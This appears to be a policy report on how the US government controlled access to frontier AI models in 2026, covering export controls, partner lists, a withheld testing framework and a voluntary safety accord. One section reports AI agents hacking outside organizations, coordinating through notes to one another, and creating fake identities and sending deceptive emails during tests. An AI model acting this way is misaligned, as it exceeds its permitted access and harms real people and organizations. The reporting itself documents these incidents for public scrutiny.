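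In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said officials had acted on their own assessment of the risks if the model spread. Asked who had done the assessment, he named CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. This seems to conflict with the New York Times' report that the department's own review of Fable 5 had found no significant concerns. Kessler also said that State, Defense and Energy had not reviewed the decision, as they would a license application, and that is-informed letters did not require it. According to the Times, officials at the National Security Agency also played no part in the decision, though the June order had just put the agency's director in charge of deciding which models were dangerous.

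Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that an unexplained letter on a Friday afternoon met none of those conditions.

### Back online, with conditions

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a key figure in the talks. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that restored some access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he called these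 organizations "certain trusted partners", a phrase that echoed the language of the June order.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the safeguards in place on June 12, it weakens the case for the shutdown.

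Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic restored it to the approved American organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government over its other partners at home and abroad. OpenAI was also limiting its newest model to selected customers at the government's request.

In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. For models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant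 to national security, it would:

- give officials earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help test them;
- tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and share its threat reports before publishing them;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also promised to join the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws. The law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the precise terms of the company's commitments to Commerce remained undisclosed. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or "should circumstances change". Lutnick's letter set no criteria for that decision and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

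The episode had also shown that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's description, the bypass found in June would have scored low on at least the first of these.

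### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on June 23. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It relied on Fable 5 and employs Canadian software developers who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company could not make up for what it lost during a suspension.

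Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model's output was protected "informational material", which the President cannot restrict under a separate law on economic emergencies. Commerce had not cited that law, so this argument probably matters less than the one about whether remote access is an export. Legion asked the court to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

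A week later, Lutnick lifted the controls. The government could then argue that there was nothing left for a judge to decide, and Legion could answer that Commerce had expressly kept the option of reimposing them. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a ruling or a dismissal.

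## Did the White House take control of who gets the most powerful models?

Officials had tried to influence who could use Anthropic's models before the June export controls. On April 29, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the company's plan to let about 70 more organizations into Project Glasswing. An unnamed administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg the same night (also carried by The Edge Singapore). About 50 organizations already had Mythos Preview, so the plan would have brought the total to roughly 120 (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026).

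Officials worried that Mythos Preview could help attackers as well as defenders, but they also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, a summary of the Journal's report, names David Sacks among those who thought the company had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Officials presumably feared that new users would slow the model down for existing ones, including the National Security Agency. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government.

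No law required Anthropic to get the White House's agreement. By June the company had added about 150 organizations, roughly twice as many as in the disputed plan. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection or Anthropic went ahead despite it, but the objection delayed the expansion by little more than a month, if at all.

The export controls gave the government much more control. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, only organizations on his list could use it. Quartz puts their number at roughly 100, about half as many as Glasswing had by then. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American, which left out the program's foreign members. For those few days, the government decided who could use one of the most powerful models, backed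 by the threat of criminal penalties, whereas it got a similar result with OpenAI by asking.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's next family of three models, and Sol was the most capable. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to offer it at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

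An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown and had let them preview the model. By the source's account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The source also said that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they were adopting a stricter approach. But GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview in the spring without prompting such a request, so the administration's approach seems to have changed as well as the models.

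The next day, OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, for "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". There were 20 partners, and they used the models through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but said in a statement that this way of deciding access should not become the "long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Altman had told employees much the same in a memo. The company said it agreed because a short preview was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also hoped to work out a repeatable process for later models, since the testing framework required by the June order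 did not exist yet.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the 20 names. OpenAI's announcement mentions only that it had shared them. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the company described sending names to the government and receiving feedback, but also that it said the government had to clear customers first. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes Altman's memo as saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) also reports that officials approved each partner individually. These accounts suggest that officials could turn a customer down, although none describes a case in which they did.

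OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and no public account suggests that officials threatened the company. But Altman was dealing with Lutnick less than two weeks after Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. It is reasonable to infer that this made refusal look risky, though no one at OpenAI has confirmed it.

Sol was not dangerous enough to hold back under OpenAI's own safety policy. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so it stayed below the policy's "Cyber Critical" level. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of chip time to look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. These results help explain why the company expected only a short delay, but they don't show that the request was unreasonable, because OpenAI chose both the tests and the threshold.

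The request also divided President Trump's allies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had opposed longer reviews in May, wrote on X that Trump had set out to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". His complaint suggests that people close to the White House saw the restriction as government policy, not just OpenAI's choice.

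The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI announced that night that all three models would launch publicly on July 9. The preview lasted 13 days, close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for and well within the 30 days of government access the June order allows.

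### What CNBC reported on July 17

Eight days after the launch, the question became whether the June restrictions had been exceptions or the start of a system. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was taking the choice of customers away from developers. The headline describes this as already happening, but the article's several claims rest on different sources.

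| Claim | Who made it | Present or future? |
|---|---|---|
| The administration has taken new steps to control future releases by dictating who gets access | Two people familiar with the matter | Steps already taken, affecting future models |
| Gold Eagle "would" put the White House in charge of approving which companies can use new models | One person, speaking anonymously | A plan |
| Developers will need explicit government approval for the partners in these releases | One person | "Going forward" |
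| The future of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program, is in doubt | CNBC's own assessment | An open question |

CNBC attributed only its broadest claim to two people. It attributed the claims about Gold Eagle and explicit approval to one person each, and did not say whether these were among the first two, so it had at least two sources and perhaps more. Both single-source claims describe what was going to happen. The article names no model whose partner list officials had controlled through the clearinghouse.

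CNBC also wrote that "until now" the decision had been up to the companies. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 and the 20 partners for GPT-5.6, both from three weeks earlier. The report's new idea was that approval would become routine.

Later reports blurred these distinctions. Quartz attributed the plan to one person and wrote that the administration was "moving to take control". This is close to CNBC's original report on Gold Eagle but leaves out the second source for the broader claim. Quartz also described a "centralized government body" with authority over partners, which goes further than anything CNBC reported its source as saying. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* mentioned both sources but presented the plan as an existing rule, stating that partner lists "now require government approval". It also changed "would" to "will" in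 CNBC's statement that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge.

On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". Controlling who gets American models would also do less to keep hacking tools from attackers if they could get a comparable model elsewhere.

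### What Gold Eagle was created to do

The White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for, on July 14, three days before CNBC's story. The Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) said it would reduce duplicate scanning, check and rank reported flaws, and get information about fixes to defenders. The announcement did not mention deciding who could use an AI model.

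In practice, Gold Eagle sorts reports of software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) says the reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software, some of it AI, then analyzes and ranks them, and the institute's CERT Coordination Center receives the results. The center can work privately with a product's maker on a fix before anyone publishes the flaw. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA said Gold Eagle was meant to supplement the work companies and researchers already do, not replace it.

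Security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that it might struggle even with this job. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts, and according to the article, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also thought a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Several private programs already did similar work, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in.

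Others saw some value in the clearinghouse. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and how to respond. Moussouris agreed that checking reports before they reached maintainers would help, if the clearinghouse did it well. But she pointed out that the government could coordinate scanning only among "the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere would go on scanning whatever they liked. If Gold Eagle cannot direct outside researchers, running it would not by itself let the White House choose a developer's customers.

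The clearinghouse's legal basis does not provide that power either. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, traces the clearinghouse to Section 2(d) of the June order and notes that it is voluntary and leaves the separate Section 3 process for frontier models unchanged. Section 3 lets developers and the government choose early users together. The technology news site The Register had already warned in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that this joint selection could give the administration a role in programs like Glasswing.

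Gold Eagle could still come to affect access. Officials said it would use Mythos, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. If a company could get a restricted model only by joining the clearinghouse, whoever admitted members would also decide who used the model. Officials might reach the same result by assigning the scanning work. A bank assigned to check a widely used program for flaws would need a model capable of finding them, and a bank without an assignment might have a weaker case for getting that model.

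The two parts of the order also share agencies, since the Treasury and CISA work on Gold Eagle and are lead agencies for the testing framework under Section 3. They could easily use the clearinghouse's members as their list of trusted partners. CNBC's source may have been describing such a plan, or may have confused the clearinghouse with the framework, which officials were still drafting in July. Either would explain why the source's claim differs from every official description of Gold Eagle, but there is no direct evidence for either.

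### The White House's denials

The White House rejected both the report of a green light for OpenAI and CNBC's account. After the OpenAI report, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order and said that any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary. Ten days later, CNBC received nearly the same answer, along with a statement that the administration "continues to collaborate with all of America's frontier labs". Neither outlet named the official, and the claims being denied were also anonymous, but the denials are formal statements of the White House's position.

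The White House had a good legal case, since neither a statute nor the June order required OpenAI to seek permission for GPT-5.6. Axios paraphrased the official as saying that the order bars mandatory licensing, but that slightly overstates the order, whose disclaimer covers only Section 3.

The denial is less convincing as an account of what happened. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request. The company could have refused, so in a narrow sense it still made the decision, but "entirely" suggests that officials had no part in setting the scope of the release. They had proposed limiting it and had commented on the names. If Axios's source was right about the conversation with Altman, Lutnick himself had spoken of the government approving the model.

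The statement fits Anthropic's experience even less well. It may have been accurate about the rules in July, because Lutnick had lifted the export controls before the official spoke. But it would have been false a few weeks earlier, and Lutnick had kept the option of reimposing them.

The official did not mention Gold Eagle in the remarks CNBC published. The general claim that companies decide the scope of their releases seems to rule out government approval of partners, but the White House did not specifically deny that it planned to use the clearinghouse this way.

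Some critics concluded that the government had already taken control. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that Trump "has assumed control over the release of powerful new frontier AI models", including who gets early access and when the public can use them. The June cases support the claim that officials could get such control when they wanted it. But GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were both open to the public by July 9, and two interventions within a month are weak evidence of a permanent system. The strongest evidence that the system is permanent is CNBC's report about future releases.

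### Partner lists after July

In August, the administration finished a testing framework that might have settled the question, but chose not to publish it. White House staff went over it with invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the meetings did not know what it contained. It was also unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign governments would qualify. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who was on the partner list.

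The official account of Gold Eagle continued to differ from CNBC's. In a fact sheet of August 14, CISA called it "a software capability" for receiving reports of flaws, checking them and removing duplicates. Cybersecurity Dive's review, published four days later, also describes it only as a way of handling vulnerabilities, but notes that the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse would work. As of early December, no one had publicly corrected CNBC's story or confirmed that Gold Eagle approved anyone's access to a model.

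In October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a broader program of its own, to which security professionals can apply, so CNBC's doubts about the future of company-run programs had not proved right in Anthropic's case. The government could still have an undisclosed role. A company can run the application process and still show officials the names, as OpenAI did in June, and outsiders are unlikely to find out while the framework and its partner list remain private.

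## What did developers agree to in August and September?

Developers accepted two voluntary arrangements with the White House within eight weeks. On August 4, administration staff and invited companies reviewed the testing framework, which lets officials examine some models before release. On September 29, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to check their own models more thoroughly. President Trump posted the accord online the same day, but the administration has refused to release the testing framework.

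### What has come out about the testing framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and that a White House official said it was complete by the August 1 deadline. Companies at the August 4 meeting included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions various smaller companies, although a source told Fortune that only a handful were in the room for the framework discussion. Fortune reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

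Almost everything else the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed sources. They told reporters that it covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The person who described the meeting to Fortune said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If these reports are right, the framework differs from the June order, which defined covered models only by their hacking ability and did not exempt models with public weights.

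For the 30-day review, officials reportedly asked developers for versions as close to launch as possible, which reviewers from several parts of the administration would examine. The model would stay in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune took this to mean the developer's own employees, though the phrase could also refer to government staff. If Fortune is right, the limit would be a real burden, since AI companies use their unreleased models for their own work.

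The threshold, the covered models, the participating companies and the partner lists all remain secret. The June order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about this in August, the White House official told Axios that information might be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

### Why smaller labs and researchers objected

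Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers a review and could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But some smaller developers of these models told Fortune they feared that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and they did not know whether they could volunteer a model for review. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that Washington worries about most, although their developers would probably not have submitted them to a voluntary American review.

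The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies have read it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The Cato Institute (2026) raised a more practical problem on August 10. When a product built on a model fails, the business that built it needs to know whether it made a mistake or the model had a flaw that the tests missed. Publishing the model's evaluation would help the business tell the difference. Foreign governments have a similar difficulty. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with other countries' governments.

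Tech Policy Press proposed a compromise in which the government would keep its tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. A computing threshold like the one in Biden's order would indicate hacking ability only crudely, but it would let a small company plan.

By September the complaints came from across the political spectrum. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported on September 8 that more than two dozen organizations had sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. The organizations did not agree on what the rules should be, but according to The Next Web, they all believed that the government has a basic responsibility to explain how it reviews frontier models. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing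 AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework.

### What the withheld records reveal

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch was now choosing, without any legal authority, which companies could release products and which customers could use them. In September, the group reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had still declined to produce the key documents.

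The Office of the National Cyber Director refused in a letter dated October 30, withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The letter and its index of withheld records are public, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes them. One of the records was the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The only document the government cited on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order from May 24, which it also withheld.

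The other 28 records are the best public evidence of how officials have dealt with partner lists. They are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners had been cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber director's office. The records fit Sam Altman's description in June of the government approving OpenAI's customers one by one, but they are hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that decisions about the scope of releases rested "entirely with the companies".

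The records date from June 25 to September 17. The earliest came before the framework, when officials were improvising arrangements for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, but the practice continued after those models returned to general or wider release. The cyber director's office seems to have run it, although CNBC's source had expected the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to take charge. Bot Mutiny's summary omits the models' names and whether officials ever rejected a partner.

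OpenAI released its Astra model during those months, so some of the emails may concern it. The emails end before the autumn releases of Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, so they can't show whether officials examined those models early or cleared partners for them. According to Forlini, Google said it had given the government access to an earlier model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July.

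The government gave several grounds for secrecy. It called the partner lists confidential business information. That is a strong reason to protect companies' customers, but it does not apply to seven pages of rules. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security information, writing that disclosure could "cause grave damage to national security". That exemption protects classified material, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remarks in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these grounds were valid.

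### Models that broke into real systems

Pressure on the White House also grew because AI companies kept disclosing that their models had attacked real organizations during tests. By early August, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents in a test involving an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. Fortune reported that the agents later shared tasks and pieces of attacks.

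Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems, then a fourth in September. Its test environments were supposed to be closed off but were connected to the internet. A similar mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 break into another company's systems and make unauthorized changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, because the internet connection was already there.

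In July, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not separate incidents, but its researchers could not fully explain why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

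These incidents raised the worry that a model could attack someone while its own developer was testing it. Since April, the debate had mostly been about officials' fear that criminals or foreign spies would use a powerful model. Restricting the model's customers is a reasonable response to that fear, but it does not prevent attacks during testing.

The framework as reported probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which The Next Web called exactly the kind of thing a government review before release would exist to address. Officials wanted models that were nearly ready to launch and would have them for at most 30 days, but OpenAI's trouble began while it was testing an unreleased model, months before anyone outside knew of it. A later review might have shown that the model was prone to such behavior, but too late to prevent the breach.

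### The Accord of September 29

The Accord covers the period that the testing framework seems to miss. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, is not listed.

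Some coverage calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its other name includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

The Accord is two pages long, with one page for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The table also gives the dates the companies accepted on December 3.

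| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment; watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks; stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
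| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by December 31 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Mascellino linked the promise about hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are meant to address this sort of failure, because an internal team that reports to independent directors can take its concerns to them when executives don't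 listen.

Outsiders had tested models such as Fable 5 before, mostly to find out what they could do and whether their safeguards would hold. An auditor under the Accord would assess the company's controls, including whether the company noticed problems during training and properly closed off its test environments.

The arrangement resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a committee of directors. But financial auditors follow detailed published standards, and the law requires companies to publish the results. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* noted that AI companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to make the findings public. Companies choose their financial auditors too, so the lack of publication is probably the more serious weakness, because outsiders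 can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one without seeing the findings.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Accord includes no fine or other penalty, though a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

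Trump seemed to think the lack of outside enforcement was unavoidable. He said models were so complex that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with bad actors, and Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it is one of the few agencies that might bring a legal case over a broken public promise.

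Companies still face some legal risk outside the Accord. OpenAI, for example, faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Officials also have informal leverage. The executives who signed had seen the Commerce Department take Anthropic's models off the market in June, and might reasonably expect a hostile response if they ignored a document Trump had signed. But this pressure depends on what the President wants at the time, and it leaves companies unsure what would count as breaking the Accord.

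At the signing, Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". An AI task force has since taken on something like this role. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is one of three vice chairs. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted a charter in October. The task force follows the Accord's progress but has no announced power to punish a company that falls behind.

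### The first deadlines

The Accord had set no dates, and the task force and the companies took nine weeks to agree on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the December 3 commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company could meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

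The commitments also vary in strength. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story reprinted in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies "committed" to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, but only "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The companies have until December 31 to announce a process for putting in place the controls against models entering other systems, so the controls themselves could come later. Because the standards will be internal, they could differ among the six companies.

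Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the news, as calling the Accord "nonbinding". Even so, the dates make it easier to check. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta or SpaceX has hired an auditor, whereas it would have been almost impossible to show that a company had broken a general promise of "robust internal controls".

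### Self-regulation, or preparation for a law?

Most early commentators saw the Accord as a return to self-regulation after a summer of government intervention. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that it formalized "industry self-regulation" as Washington's response to the safety failures, and called it "deliberately light-touch". The administration did not dispute this. On the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

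Critics thought the Accord was inadequate. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. The Accord does little about that competition. A company whose auditor finds a serious problem would still have to decide whether to delay a model while its rivals went ahead.

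The Accord can be read as preparation for a law, since it includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Two signatories also treated it as unfinished. Zuckerberg said the idea was "that this is a start". Amodei used similar words and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Voluntary practice can make a later law easier to write. Congress would find it simpler to require safety audits once several companies had hired auditors and worked out what to measure. Companies already paying for audits would also have less reason to resist a requirement, and some reason to want their competitors to pay too. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), however, the Cato Institute analyst who had criticized the administration in May welcomed the Accord because he thought it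 could lead to a standard for self-regulation, though he also saw unanswered questions. If companies could show that such a standard worked, they would have a good argument against a law.

So far the evidence favors the first view. The sentence about future laws includes no date or triggering condition, and the White House attached no draft bill. Speaker Johnson told reporters that the House's earlier AI principles and legislative solutions had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in technology and that consensus was "elusive". The December deadlines are a modest sign that the promises could become firmer, because officials have begun to make specific requests with due dates. The first test will come in January if a company misses a deadline.

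## Is this a licensing system, and is it justified?

No law required any company to join the testing framework or sign the Accord, but critics on the left and the right argue that the United States has had de facto licensing of frontier models since June.

An ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new drugs, has five parts. The law requires a company to apply before it sells a drug, and the company can read the criteria in advance. A known agency decides. A company that sells without approval faces penalties, and one whose application fails can appeal. The table compares the three main ways officials have controlled or influenced access to models since June with these five parts.

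| Part | Export controls on Anthropic (June 12–30) | GPT-5.6 preview (June 26–July 9) | Testing framework (since August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Yes, before giving foreigners access | No, only a request | No |
| Published criteria | General export rules, but no test for AI models | None | None; the threshold is classified |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Unclear; two White House offices and the Commerce Department took part | NSA director for covered models; apparently the national cyber director's office for early customers |
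| Penalty | Civil and criminal | None announced | None announced |
| Appeal | No right to one in the letter lifting the controls | None announced | None under the June order |

### Where the label fits

The export controls came closest to a licensing system, since Anthropic needed a license and risked prosecution without one. But the requirement applied to one company for 18 days, and no developer could have looked it up beforehand. The Commerce Department can control a product by giving it a category on a public list. Harvard Law Review noted that the category planned for model weights disappeared when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025.

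The GPT-5.6 preview had fewer of the formal parts of a licensing system, but it was better evidence of a general policy. The journalist Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the preview had settled whether officials were singling out Anthropic. In August, Adam Conner wrote in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." He reasoned that after June 12 every developer knew what could happen to a company that resisted. Conner used the same label in an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, so the two articles are one person's view.

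The testing framework does not require developers to apply, and no penalty has been announced, but officials do make decisions under it. The NSA director designates the covered models and, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, also helps set the standard for designating them, with no outside check. The index of records that the White House withheld in October indicates that officials were still clearing early customers in mid-September. No public record shows a developer waiting for consent to a general release after GPT-5.6. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how early customers get access, but it is much less certain that it describes how models reach the public.

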